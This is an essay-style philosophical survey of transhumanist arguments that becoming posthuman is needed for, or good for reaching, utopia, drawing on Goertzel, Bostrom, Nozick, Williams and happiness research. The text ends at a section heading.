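# Becoming posthuman as a route to a good outcome

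## What the proposal says

Transhumanism is the view that people may, and often should, use technology to take their bodies and minds past their present limits. Some transhumanists see this as a way, perhaps the only way, to reach a really good future. They think people as they are now could not live in a utopia, a society that leaves its members little or nothing important to wish otherwise, because some of the obstacles are in people themselves, who get bored with what they have, quarrel over status, lose their memory and die. A technological singularity, a period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes technology advance faster than ordinary people can follow, might make it possible to alter a mind deeply enough to remove these obstacles. People who accepted the alteration would no longer be human in the usual sense and could live in ways that no human can.

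The idea took shape mostly outside academic philosophy. In the late 1990s its main forum was the Extropy list, an email list for people who wanted to discuss thinking machines, life extension and moving minds into computers. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and member of the list, described a split among its members in a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. One group expected upgraded humans to stay in charge, smarter and ageless but still recognisably human. A smaller group, which included Goertzel and which he guessed was a tenth of the list, thought it obvious that human minds fall far short of what physics allows. This split roughly matches the difference between moderate enhancement, which raises a person's capacities within or near the human range, and radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond it and which the proposal requires.

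### The Ten Cosmist Convictions

One of the most compact statements of the hope is a list that the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco posted to the Order of Cosmic Engineers mailing list. Goertzel edited and slightly extended it, then published it as "Ten Cosmist Convictions" near the front of *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel 2010). Cosmism is his name for a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the universe, and of seeking joy, growth and freedom for all beings.

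The first conviction is that humans will merge with technology. Some will remain human, with a much wider and always growing range of options, while others "will grow into new forms of intelligence far beyond the human domain". The second is that people will learn to upload minds, so those who choose to leave biology behind will have an indefinite lifespan. Some uploads will merge with one another and with AIs, which will force everyone to rethink what a self is, "but we will be able to cope". The next convictions cover travel to the stars, virtual worlds that support sentient life, and the resurrection of the dead by copying them into the future. Later ones cover abundance for every mind that wants it, a new form of regulation to stop the creation of minds from exhausting resources, and new ethical systems. The tenth is that all these changes will improve the experience of "humans and our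 creations and successors", and lead to states of awareness with "depth, breadth and wonder far beyond that accessible to 'legacy humans'".

"Legacy" is computing slang for an old system still running after something newer has arrived, so the phrase sounds somewhat dismissive. The neutral term is *unaugmented human*, meaning a person whose mind and body remain within the ordinary human range.

Prisco added a note explaining that "will", which appears in nearly every item, expresses intention, not inevitability: we want this, we are confident we can do it, and we will try our hardest. The convictions are therefore closer to a programme than to a forecast, and they are stated without supporting arguments. Goertzel acknowledges this and says that nobody can prove a world-view "correct"; people either adopt one or don't.

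The tenth conviction also combines three kinds of beneficiary in one phrase: humans who change, AIs that humans create, and *successors* (minds that come after present people but are not later forms of them). A future in which only the successors flourished might satisfy most of the list, but it would disappoint readers who hoped to live in it themselves.

Goertzel partly recognizes the difficulty. He writes that sufficiently advanced minds will quite possibly find Cosmism as silly as every other "legacy human" philosophy. He adds in brackets that, even if something continuous with him is still around by then, it may not identify itself as the same self as the Ben Goertzel of 2010. This aside is central to the difficulty, but not identifying with an earlier self is different from not being that self. A reformed drunkard, for example, may disown the man he was and still owe that man's debts.

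### How far Goertzel goes

Goertzel writes mainly about the limits of human societies, and he does not go as far as saying that utopia is closed to unaugmented people. *Some Cosmist Principles* (Goertzel 2010) includes the sentence "There is no ideal human society given the constraints and habits of human brains." In the book he adds that human cognitive limits restrict how well anyone can structure a society, that scarcity restricts it further, and that any society of legacy humans is bound to be at least slightly disturbed. He concludes that the best course is to redefine the human mind and abolish material scarcity.

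But Goertzel then considers whether the second half of that remedy could work alone. Suppose that everyone had free access to convincing virtual worlds and to molecular assemblers (machines that build goods molecule by molecule). People would have little reason to fight over resources, and might settle in small enclaves, each with its own beliefs and way of life. Goertzel calls such possibilities "utopic" from the present perspective, and the people in these enclaves have ordinary brains. He says that changing the brain is the only solution only in a more pessimistic case, where humans are perverse enough to keep fighting viciously amid plenty.

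So Goertzel does not make the strong claim. It also doesn't follow from what he does say, because a society might be a little neurotic and still leave its members with nothing important they would wish were different. His later work has a different emphasis. In *The Consciousness Explosion* (2024), he suggests that a "machine takeover" would look quite different if humans themselves became the machines, slowly enough for it to feel like a move to a new kind of humanity. In the debate with Shapira, he talks about curing ageing, death and scarcity, and says superintelligence may be the only thing that can stop humans from destroying themselves.

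The strong version is best treated as a reconstruction that presses remarks like Goertzel's further than he does. It still deserves attention, because if unaugmented people can reach utopia too, becoming posthuman is one attractive option among several, and nobody has to do it to get a world worth having. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known popular writer on the singularity, seems to leave room for that milder view. According to *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel 2004), he sometimes imagines a world much like the present one, but with better gadgets and without death, disease, poverty and madness. In *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, a review of Kurzweil's latest book, Sarosiek (2025) complains that Kurzweil neglects the ethical, social and existential dilemmas that such changes would bring.

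### The main terms

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* warns that writers use "singularity" in several senses, and adds its own definition. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularized the word, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses the word for an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines builds a more intelligent one. He traces this argument to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Goertzel adds that the nature of experience would change as much as it did when language and rational thought first appeared.

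Goertzel also uses a broader word, "Transcension", for any fundamental change in life and mind that technology brings about, at whatever speed. A Transcension might come through slow, steady progress, ten thousand years from now. The proposal requires only a Transcension, since a person could in principle become posthuman even if technology advanced slowly. But fast change leaves less time to look after those who do not take part, and it may make it harder to survive as the same person. The whole proposal is conditional on a singularity or something like it, and researchers in 2026 remained divided on that prospect. Goertzel told Shapira that he expected human-level AI around 2029 and vastly superhuman AI within about three years of that, but this is the forecast of one committed optimist.

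A *posthuman* is a being with at least one central capacity (health span, cognition or emotion) far beyond what any present human can reach without new technology. Under this definition, a posthuman might still have a biological body. A *transhuman* is a person partly changed in that direction, though Goertzel also uses the word for far more advanced minds, including AIs that were never human.

One route to becoming posthuman is *uploading*, which means running a person's mind on a computer by copying or replacing the working structure of the brain. There are several ways to do this, and they may differ in whether the person survives. David Pearce's *Biointelligence Explosion* describes a genetic route, in which "biohackers" edit their own DNA in a feedback loop and biological humans become first transhumans and then posthumans.

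Most arguments about survival depend on the difference between *numerical identity*, which means being one and the same individual over time, and mere similarity. If a neighbour loses your umbrella and buys you another of the same make and colour, the new one may be exactly like the old, but it is not the umbrella you lent. If he instead returns the original after ten years, faded and repaired, it is still the same umbrella, though it looks quite different. In *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom 2010), a posthuman writes to the reader as "one of your possible futures". The letter's appeal depends on the posthuman being numerically identical to the reader, and it would be a different sort of invitation if it came from a happy stranger who shared the reader's memories.

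Some philosophers doubt that numerical identity is what people should care about, and focus on psychological relations instead. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links of memory, intention, belief and character between a person at two times. *Psychological continuity* is an unbroken chain of overlapping strong connections. If the chain is long enough, two selves can be continuous with almost no direct links between them, and a posthuman life might be very long.

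### The argument in six premises

Neither Prisco nor Goertzel lays the case out as an argument. Set out in full, it needs something like the following premises.

1. Certain limits keep unaugmented humans from living in a utopia.
2. Those limits belong to human minds and not to minds as such.
3. Technology can change a person in such a way that he or she loses them.
4. The person survives the change, or the result is good even if the person does not.
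5. The new life is better by a standard that we should accept.
6. The world as a whole, including those who stay human, does not pay for it.

The first two premises must be true of the same limits, so the proposal needs obstacles to utopia caused by features of human minds that other minds could lack. Abundance or better institutions could remove an obstacle caused by people's circumstances without new minds, and a new mind would not help with an obstacle that affects every possible mind. The essay *Engineering Utopia* gives the example of pain. No law of physics requires pain, which evolved as one way to make creatures avoid and tend injuries, so a change in biology might remove it.

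Goertzel's remarks locate obstacles in all three places. Scarcity is a matter of circumstance, yet in *Robust Cognitive Strategies for Resource-Rich Minds* (Goertzel 2023) he argues that living with it shapes how a mind thinks, so some of what we take to be human nature may be a response to scarcity. He counts the computing resources needed for thought among the scarce things, and a brain of fixed size cannot keep adding more of them. He also mentions in passing in the *Manifesto* that pain and pleasure have some innate connection in any finite mind. If this is true, enhancement cannot remove that obstacle. Finally, he expects new and more advanced dilemmas to replace each one that technology resolves. His future is therefore a process of growth without a finished state, and "utopia" may not be the right word for it.

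His discussion of plenty raises a further difficulty. He grants that resources will never be infinite, but argues that scarcity could shrink almost to nothing relative to human desires, because a person can consume only so much and still remain human. Abundance therefore depends on limited human appetites, which posthumans might not share.

Premise 3 is separate from premise 2 because building a new mind without the limits would not free any existing person from them. Premise 4 is an either-or claim whose halves appeal to different people. Someone who hopes to enjoy posthuman life wants the first half to be true, while the second is enough for someone who mainly wants the universe to contain excellent minds. Premise 4 is also in tension with premise 3, because the deeper the change needed to remove the limits, the less obvious it is that anyone survives it. Vinge had this worry about minds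 that never stop growing. Goertzel lists a similar question among his principles, asking how much, or how fast, a human mind can evolve before it loses its individual identity.

If premise 1 is false, becoming posthuman is not necessary, but it may still be good if the other premises hold (with the limits in question now only making human life worse than it could be). A critic who shows that ordinary people could live in a utopia therefore refutes the strong version of the proposal, but not the more modest version that becoming posthuman would be good.

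### Three tests of a good outcome

The more modest version of the proposal requires only a *good outcome*, which is a lower standard than utopia. This standard has three tests: whether things go well for those who become posthuman, for those who do not, and as a whole. The third test covers every being whose interests count in their own right (that is, every being with *moral status*). These may include AIs that were never human, so the results of the first two tests do not settle the third.

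Goertzel's 2004 essay shows how the tests can give different results. He starts from the goal of maximising happiness, but worries that it could lead to a "universal orgasm", a cosmos that is one constant wave of bliss, in which mind, life and everything else we know might have vanished. To exclude that outcome, he adds the goal of growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Yet the human race would probably not survive in a universe that maximised both, since humans are far from maximally happy and, in Goertzel's words, "basically begging to be transcended". By this principle the outcome would be excellent overall, even though it would mean the end for people who had wanted to stay human.

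He fixes this by adding a third value, choice, so that sentient beings may decide their own destiny, even if they prefer unhappiness or stagnation. In the *Manifesto*, he guesses that the vast majority of humans will eventually transform themselves, but says that others should respect the choices of those who want to remain human. However, he weighs choice against the other two values and says explicitly that it is not an absolute commandment. When the wills of two beings conflict, his principle favours the one whose choice will lead to more happiness and growth in the universe. In a dispute between a posthuman and a person who has stayed human, that will usually be the posthuman.

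## The limits said to keep unaugmented humans from utopia

In December 2012 the website Singularity Weblog published a short exchange on the first two premises, that certain limits keep unaugmented humans out of utopia and that other kinds of mind could lack those limits. In *Utopia?! Get real!*, Morris (2012) wrote that humans "simply aren't equipped to build a Utopia or even to live in one". He argued that people evolved for an imperfect world, and could have abundance, immortality and superintelligence and still wish for things to be different. Three days later, a writer using the pseudonym Singularity Utopia (2012) replied in *Utopia is Inevitable!*. The writer agreed that humans are not equipped for utopia, but added that they are not naturally equipped to talk to someone on the other side of the world either. Technology solved that problem, the writer argued, and augmentation will solve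 the others.

So neither writer doubts premise 1. They disagree about premise 2: Morris thinks transhumans will go on muddling through for ever, much as people do now, while Singularity Utopia thinks people can leave their flaws behind. Neither offers much evidence. The telephone is an odd example for Singularity Utopia to choose, since it changed what people could do without altering their minds. Whether an obstacle to utopia can also be overcome without altering minds depends on the obstacle.

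### Adaptation to good fortune

Psychologists have studied hedonic adaptation far more than the other proposed limits. Often called the hedonic treadmill, it is the tendency of happiness to return to a baseline after a person's circumstances change. If happiness always returned fully to its baseline, no improvement in society could make people lastingly happier, and utopia would require different brains. Bostrom (2003) came close to this view in *Transhumanist Values*, where he listed mood among the basic human limitations. He wrote that people's usual level of well-being seems to be largely genetic, and that life events have little long-term effect on it.

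*Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) is the classic evidence. It compared 22 winners of major lottery prizes with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls and took less pleasure in mundane events. The researchers had predicted this, expecting ordinary pleasures to suffer by contrast with the thrill of winning, and the new pleasures that money buys to lose their value as the winners got used to them.

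The accident victims were less happy than the controls, though by less than one might expect, as the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack points out in Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026). Later writers often summarised the study as showing that winners are no happier than other people and, wrongly, that the paralysed are no less happy. Schimmack adds that the researchers measured each person only once, so they could not observe anyone adapting, and that nobody ever replicated the study. The sample of 22 winners is also too small to distinguish a modest gain from no gain.

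A later Swedish study, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020), provided a much better test. It surveyed 3,362 lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and compared them only within groups where chance alone had decided the size of the prize, so differences in well-being could not be due to the kind of person who wins. An after-tax prize of $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 of a standard deviation, and the gain did not shrink over time. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

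This gives the treadmill argument some support. The effect on life satisfaction is small (if it grows in proportion to the prize, a million dollars would raise life satisfaction by about a third of a standard deviation), and people's moods may not have improved at all. But whether a society is a utopia depends on what its members would still wish were different. That is closer to a judgement about one's life than to a mood, and people's judgements of their lives did improve and stayed improved.

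The evidence against full adaptation is stronger for losses. Richard Lucas used two large national panels, one German and one British, to follow people from before they became disabled until years afterwards. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. Replication Index cautions that many people in the panels were old and their health may have kept getting worse, which would hide any adaptation. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, estimated that people recover about 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability is. Unemployment has a similarly persistent effect, but it mostly disappears when the person finds another job. In a summary quoted in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?*, the psychologist Ed Diener and his colleagues found that people adapted completely to marriage but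 not to unemployment or severe disability, even after many years.

This is fairly good news for unaugmented people, because if some misfortunes do lasting harm, a society can permanently improve lives by preventing them, without altering anyone's brain. Some gains do fade, however. In a randomised experiment, very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay received prefabricated houses. They remained more satisfied with their housing, but the rise in their satisfaction with life in general disappeared within about 28 months.

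There may still be a ceiling on how good ordinary people can feel, and Pearce wants to raise it. He expects parents to choose genes that give their children a higher baseline, and expects later biohackers to edit their reward circuitry to make unpleasant experience physically impossible. Editing out unpleasant experience would plainly take people beyond the human range, but raising the baseline need not, because Bostrom himself mentions the lucky few whose temperament "plays in a major key". If everyone had the temperament of the most cheerful people now alive, they would still be unaugmented humans in the sense that matters to premise 1. According to *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life*, one of Diener's revisions to the treadmill theory was that most people are already happy most of the time.

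### Goods that only some can have

Singularity Utopia claims that scarcity causes every crime, war and disagreement, and that technology will eradicate all forms of it. Positional goods are a counterexample. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for goods whose value to one person depends on how much other people have, such as a senior post, an unspoilt view or a qualification few others hold. Standing on tiptoe in a crowd similarly helps a person see better only if the others don't do it too. Growth can't remove this kind of scarcity, because only one person can be the best pianist even if everyone has a piano.

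People seem to care about how they compare with others. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. They could earn $50,000 where others earned $25,000, or $100,000 where others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, where they would have less money but more than everyone else. Far fewer made the equivalent choice about holiday time, so people don't care about relative position equally in everything. The question was hypothetical, and income is the easiest thing to compare.

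People's standards also rise with what they have, which is a milder version of the same problem. Replication Index gives the example of two-bedroom flats, which now often have two bathrooms, whereas whole families used to share one. People work longer to pay for the extra bathroom. Some opt out and move into homes of 20 square metres, which suggests that unaugmented people can choose not to keep up with rising standards.

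Raising everyone's abilities would leave their ranking unchanged, so better minds might not make people think they are any more capable. Trotsky had predicted that under communism the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick replied that such an average person would not think he was much good at anything, since people judge how well they do something by how well others do it.

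Changing what people want is more promising than changing what they can do, because someone who didn't care about rank would lose nothing by coming second. But posthumans might still care about rank. Nozick's own remedy is social and works for ordinary people. A society can have many activities and no agreed ranking of them, so that a mediocre lawyer can be the best fiddler in the village. This reduces the pain of losing without making the top places less scarce.

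### One society for everyone

Morris also objected that one person's utopia is another's nightmare, and that someone would always be writing rude words on the walls. Nozick had already made the first point. According to Essential Scholars (2023), he listed some forty people, including Elizabeth Taylor, Socrates, Buddha, Thomas Edison and Picasso, then added "you, and your parents" and asked whether one kind of life is best for each of them. He thought it incredible that one society is best for everyone, and even more incredible that we already know enough to describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes his comparison with cavemen devising the best possible society for all time.

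*What is Utopia?* (2016), a post by the philosopher John Danaher on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, reconstructs the argument behind the list roughly as follows.

1. A world is a utopia if it is stable, meaning that its members know of no other world they would rather be in.
2. People judge this by their own standards.
3. Those standards differ. Two people may both value work and family and still disagree about which comes first.
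4. So it is very unlikely that any single world is stable for everyone.
5. The nearest thing to utopia is therefore a framework, or "meta-utopia", in which people can found, join and leave many different communities.

Nozick equated this framework with a minimal state, which only protects people's rights. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, finds Nozick's arguments for this inadequate, but someone can still accept the framework and prefer a larger state to run it.

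The framework still has some practical problems. In Nozick's model, people create worlds by imagining them, but Bader points out that changing communities in real life can be expensive. People may stay in a second-best community only because leaving would cost too much, and its stability would then not be evidence of utopia. Real communities also interfere with one another. Abundance would reduce both problems, and Singularity Utopia's fallback, a new universe for anyone who disagrees, would almost remove them. Creating these universes would be a feat of engineering, and they would suit people with ordinary minds. However, people who want company could still lose it, because the other inhabitants of a world in Nozick's model are also free to leave.

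The framework cannot satisfy the people Nozick called imperialists, who would force everyone into one pattern of life. If their utopia requires their neighbours to conform and the neighbours don't want to, no amount of wealth will give both what they want. Nozick suspected that some socialists were tempted to use force because they sensed how few people would choose socialism voluntarily, and noted that only about six percent of adult Israelis had chosen to live on a kibbutz.

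One could instead change the neighbours' minds, or the imperialist's. Singularity Utopia expects disagreement to disappear once logic is "utterly dominant", but logic alone won't settle whether work matters more than family. Editing people's preferences directly might settle it, but Nozick's model forbids this for good reason. If a world's creator could specify what its inhabitants want, he could make them love it, and any world would then be a utopia. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the milder case of a woman who wants to be a dancer only because her mother drilled the wish into her. Few would say that this makes dancing the best life for her. Someone who freely chose to revise her own preferences would be in a better position, but a single utopia would require a very large number of people to choose revisions in the same direction.

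Disagreement therefore rules out a single utopia for everybody, but it still allows many different ones. But Nozick's standard is weaker than it sounds. Bader notes that it assesses only institutions, so a world could meet it and still be miserable in other respects. A community may have exactly the constitution its members want while many of them suffer from chronic pain or unrequited love.

### Boredom in a very long life

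The best-known argument that people could not enjoy living for ever comes from Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973). It takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father tried out an elixir of life on her. She is 342 years old and has stayed physically 42 for three centuries. Everything has become joyless to her, and in the end she refuses another dose and dies.

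Williams thought her boredom was no accident. His argument depends on what he called *categorical desires*, which give a person a reason to go on living, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up. Other desires, such as the desire not to have toothache, only assume that one will be alive. IEET, the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, summarises his worry as the exhaustion of categorical desires, which results in tedium. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could matter to a woman of that character will eventually have happened to her. Her character might change enough to supply new desires, but Williams also required that the future self be recognisably the person who wanted to live on.

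The standard reply, from John Martin Fischer's *Why Immortality is Not so Bad* (1994), distinguishes two kinds of pleasure. Some are self-exhausting. A person who climbs a mountain to prove to himself that he can has no reason to climb it again. Others, such as good food, sex, music, prayer and meditation, are repeatable. People tire of these if they have too much at once, but the appetite returns. A life with a sensible mixture of them need not become boring however long it lasts, and there is no reason to demand that an endless life have no dull stretches when every ordinary life has some.

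A defender of Williams could answer that repeatable pleasures, such as a good dinner, improve life for someone who will be alive anyway but give no one a reason to go on living. This seems too strict. Plenty of old people have finished their large projects and still want to see another spring, and it would be strange to tell them they have no real reason to. But nobody knows whether that wish would last three hundred years, since the longest human life on record is 122 years and Elina is a fictional character whose unhappiness was the playwright's choice.

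She is also a posthuman rather than an unaugmented human. Her health span alone qualifies her, though her mind is ordinary. Her story may be a warning against extending life and changing nothing else, but it doesn't describe anything that keeps people with normal lifespans out of utopia, since few of them have exhausted what the world offers by the time they reach 85.

These people face death, which supports premise 1 better than boredom does. A person who badly wants to live longer has something important to wish were different, however good her society is. Bostrom observes that seven or eight decades are often too few to complete even one major project. Good institutions and medicine can help more people live out a normal lifespan, but they can't extend anyone's life far beyond it without making that person posthuman. Still, the change needed is a cure for ageing, which need not alter how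 anyone thinks or feels.

Enhancing the mind as well might even bring boredom on faster. The pleasures Fischer calls repeatable probably stay enjoyable partly because people forget. A listener who perfectly recalled every performance she had heard might enjoy the next one less.

### Purpose once machines do everything

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes two stages of human redundancy that could follow if machines did every job better and more cheaply than people. In shallow redundancy, nobody needs human labour, but people still have useful things to do in their own time. In deep redundancy, those activities are no longer useful either. There is no need to exercise if a pill keeps you equally fit, or to shop if a machine can choose what you like better than you can. A robot might even be better than parents at much of what they do for their children. People could still do all these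 things, but nothing would depend on their doing them.

Evidence about unemployment bears on the first stage. Losing a job lowers life satisfaction for as long as the unemployment lasts. Replication Index finds that in German data most of this effect comes from lower satisfaction with income, and some comes from the loss of status, purpose and daily structure. Retirees lose little spending power and no status, and retirement does not have the same effect. A rich society that didn't look down on people without jobs could probably avoid most of the harm. But a retired man may still look after his grandchildren or keep the accounts of the bowls club, so we can learn little from his contentment about deep redundancy, where nobody needs him for those things either.

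In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher welcomes the end of paid work but fears that automation will also cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world, for example in science. He compares two responses. In the "cyborg utopia", people merge with technology to remain the ones who get things done. In the "virtual utopia", which he prefers, they give up that role and devote themselves to games, a term he uses broadly to cover many crafts and skills.

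He takes his account of games from Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), where playing a game means choosing to overcome obstacles that one could have avoided. A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole could carry it there. Because the golfer wants to get it there with a club, a machine that does it better doesn't make playing pointless. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and people still play chess. Bostrom similarly suggests that people can give one another purposes. For example, if your friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, no machine can supply it.

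Many readers will see this as a come-down. Curing a disease matters in a way that winning at golf does not, and anyone who has done the first might find it hard to settle for the second. But becoming posthuman doesn't obviously help. If every disease has been cured, a posthuman has none left to cure either. Editing a brain could give it a strong feeling of purpose, but people who worry about purpose want there to be something that needs doing, and a feeling won't provide that. Insofar as the loss is real, it comes from living in a world whose important problems are solved, so it limits every mind in that world and fails premise 2. The cyborg route avoids this loss only while some problems remain, and only if the cyborgs can keep up with the machines.

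### Why imagined utopias seem dull

A more general suspicion is that utopia would be dull, and utopian writers have done much to encourage it. Philosophical Disquisitions says that even the best minds tend to disappoint when they describe utopia, and cites the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a commune that breeds conformity into its members. If nobody can describe a utopia that appeals to us, perhaps unaugmented humans could not enjoy one.

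Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, offered other explanations in a series of essays on what he called "fun theory", published on LessWrong and its predecessor in 2008 and 2009. One is that traditional heavens are designed to sound good when people first hear about them. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear that he will never have to work again, but he would hear the news only once and then be idle for ever. Yudkowsky advises imagining a typical day instead. Another explanation is that stories need trouble, so a novelist who writes about people without serious problems will lose her readers, even if those people are having a better time than the readers are. He adds that most invented utopias remove difficulty altogether, whereas people enjoy hard tasks that they can get better at.

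If this is right, utopias seem dull mostly because of how they are described. The dullness can help us design a better utopia, but it is weak evidence about who could live in one. Several of Yudkowsky's recommendations suit ordinary people well, including real challenges, pleasant surprises that nobody spoils, and communities small enough for each member to be noticeably good at something. Small communities would also make competition for positional goods somewhat less painful.

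One strand of fun theory does favour the posthuman route. Yudkowsky argues that novelty has to teach you something, and that a mind of fixed size will eventually learn all the general lessons within its reach, after which further examples teach it nothing new. He discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has edited himself to be enthralled by carving table legs and has made more than 160,000 of them. The character is never bored, but Yudkowsky doesn't think this is a good way to spend eternity. He thinks the better solution is a mind that keeps growing. But the argument applies only to someone who lives long enough to run out of things to learn. Like Elina's boredom, it isn't a problem for a person who dies at ninety.

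### A very good future short of utopia

A society of unaugmented humans could fall short of utopia by a strict standard and still offer better lives than almost any that people have lived so far. It might have ended poverty and most disease, with people healthy until near the end of a normal lifespan and about as cheerful by temperament as the happiest people today. They could move cheaply between communities that live in very different ways. Machines would do the work, no one would be ashamed of having no job, and people would spend their days on friends, children, music and difficult games. They would still die, some would still mind coming second, and a few would want to run everyone else's lives.

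Premise 1 is compatible with all of this, since it would be true however far short of utopia unaugmented humans fall. Utopia is a very high standard, perhaps so high that posthumans would fall short too, as Morris believes and as Goertzel's expectation of ever more advanced dilemmas also suggests. In that case, the failure of unaugmented humans to reach utopia would be no reason to become something else. Morris considers muddling through the permanent condition of humans and transhumans alike, and says he "wouldn't swap it for anything".

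Someone whose life is short and wretched may also reasonably gamble on a transformation she might not survive, but someone in the society just described has much more to lose. The proposal therefore needs firmer support for its later premises in the same world where technology would make it feasible.

Bostrom answers that the experiences open to humans are probably a tiny part of what is possible. He compares us with chimpanzees, who cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy. Even the best possible chimpanzee society would lack most of what we value, and its members would not know what they were missing. Perhaps the same is true of the best human society. But this is a different argument from the one in premise 1. On this argument, unaugmented people could be content, but they would be content with too little, so Bostrom has to show that the goods they would miss are good for us.

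The table shows how each limit would respond to the two remedies. Ageing and death, one of the limits listed, is a stronger candidate than most for supporting both of the first two premises.

| Limit | Evidence that it binds people | Would a better world remove it? | Would a changed mind remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic adaptation | Good, but adaptation is partial | In part, by preventing lasting losses | Largely; some of the gain lies within the human range |
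| Positional goods | Their scarcity is certain; how much people mind varies | No, though many kinds of success soften it | Only by removing the wish to rank |
| Disagreement about the good life | Good | Mostly, through many communities | Only by rewriting preferences |
| Ageing and death | Certain | No, it can only delay them | No; this needs a changed body |
| Boredom in a very long life | Thought experiments only | Perhaps, through repeatable pleasures | Perhaps, if the person survives the change |
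| Loss of purpose | Indirect | In part, through games and shared purposes | No, if nothing important is left to do |
| Dullness of imagined utopias | Weak; it mostly concerns descriptions | Yes, through better design | Only very long lives might need it |

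## The case that becoming posthuman would be good for us

People could be content with a human life and still be missing something better. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) tries to show that this is true of us. His case does not depend on the claim that unaugmented humans cannot reach utopia.

He sorts the objections to becoming posthuman into five levels. The first three are that it is impossible, that it would cost too much or be too dangerous, and that it would be bad for society. The fourth is that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, and the fifth is that they might be good, but not for us. He answers only the last two, so even if he is completely right, he hasn't shown whether anyone should attempt the change.

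### Two theses about posthuman lives

Bostrom defines a posthuman by three capacities that are broader than their names suggest. Healthspan includes staying active and productive as well as healthy. Cognition includes memory and reasoning, but also special faculties such as those for music, humour and mathematics. Emotion includes enjoying life and responding to events and other people with fitting feelings.

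His first thesis is that some possible posthuman lives would be very good. He accepts that others would be horrible, as some human lives are. His second thesis is that, for most people now alive, there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them.

Becoming posthuman would not necessarily be good for us even if posthuman lives were better than ours. Bostrom's example is Joe Bloggs, who agrees that Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. It might still be bad for Bloggs to turn into Haydn. He might not survive the change, and if he did, he might have to break commitments that matter to him more than composing does. If Bloggs is devoted to his wife, and she wants above all for him to stay human, becoming posthuman could be bad for him on balance. But few commitments are like this. Someone who has promised to finish a book or look after a friend could usually do it at least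 as well with a better memory and a longer life.

"Good" here means good for the person whose life it is. Bostrom treats the three capacities as normally, but not always, good, like health and money. A robber may kill a rich man for his money, and a novelist may need a short illness to write her masterpiece, but it is still sensible to want money and health.

### People already want more

Bostrom thinks people who reject his theses have more to explain than people who accept them, because the theses extend what nearly everyone already values. People install air bags, ask for higher pay in dangerous jobs, spend heavily on education, drink coffee to stay alert and try to control their tempers. If more health, understanding and emotional range is good up to the present human maximum, anyone who thinks it stops being good there needs a reason, since that maximum is only where evolution happened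 to leave us.

Bostrom's evidence is strongest for health. One American survey asked people how long they would like to live, and only 27% chose 100 or more. Yet later in the same survey, 64% said living to 100 would be worth it even if they had to watch their diet, exercise, and avoid smoking, alcohol and stress. Bostrom suspects the answers differed because people took the first question as a chance to sound wise about mortality and the second as a more practical choice. In another study, of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve.

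Bostrom adds that old people are the best judges of whether life at their age is worth continuing. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, yet most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. Similarly, a healthy woman of 90 knows more about the value of another year at 90 than she did at 20. He admits in a note that an irrational fear of death might distort her judgement.

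For cognition, Bostrom relies on the observation that gifted people seem at least as keen to improve as everyone else. A musical child usually practises more than a child with no ear for music. Fame and money might explain some of this, so he imagines people who must spend the rest of their lives in solitary confinement with books, instruments and paints. He guesses that the most gifted would still work at least as hard at their gifts as the others. A gain in ability, unlike a gain in money, doesn't seem to be worth much less to people who already have a lot.

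Emotion is the hardest of the three, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement beyond treating obvious illness such as severe depression. Bostrom suggests that there may be valuable feelings that no human brain can produce. We may be like children who cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. He does not insist that posthuman levels of emotion are possible.

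Some readers will feel that an ability bought from a clinic is worth less than one acquired by hard work, just as a gold medal is worth little to a cheat. Bostrom replies that a medal's value depends on how the athlete won it, but he considers posthuman capacities to be more like health, which people value no less when a doctor restores it.

Bostrom also has an argument from ignorance. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a valley. One day a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea stretching to the horizon. It would be reasonable to suppose that so much land contains great riches. Bostrom thinks it is also reasonable to suppose that there is great value in the enormous range of lives that posthumans could lead and humans could not.

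This is a decent argument for the first thesis, which requires only that some posthuman ways of living are good. But others are presumably bad, and people who became posthuman without knowing which were which could end up worse off than those who stayed human. The argument therefore supports the second thesis only if people can find the good ways of living and turn back from the bad ones.

### A gradual change and a letter from the future

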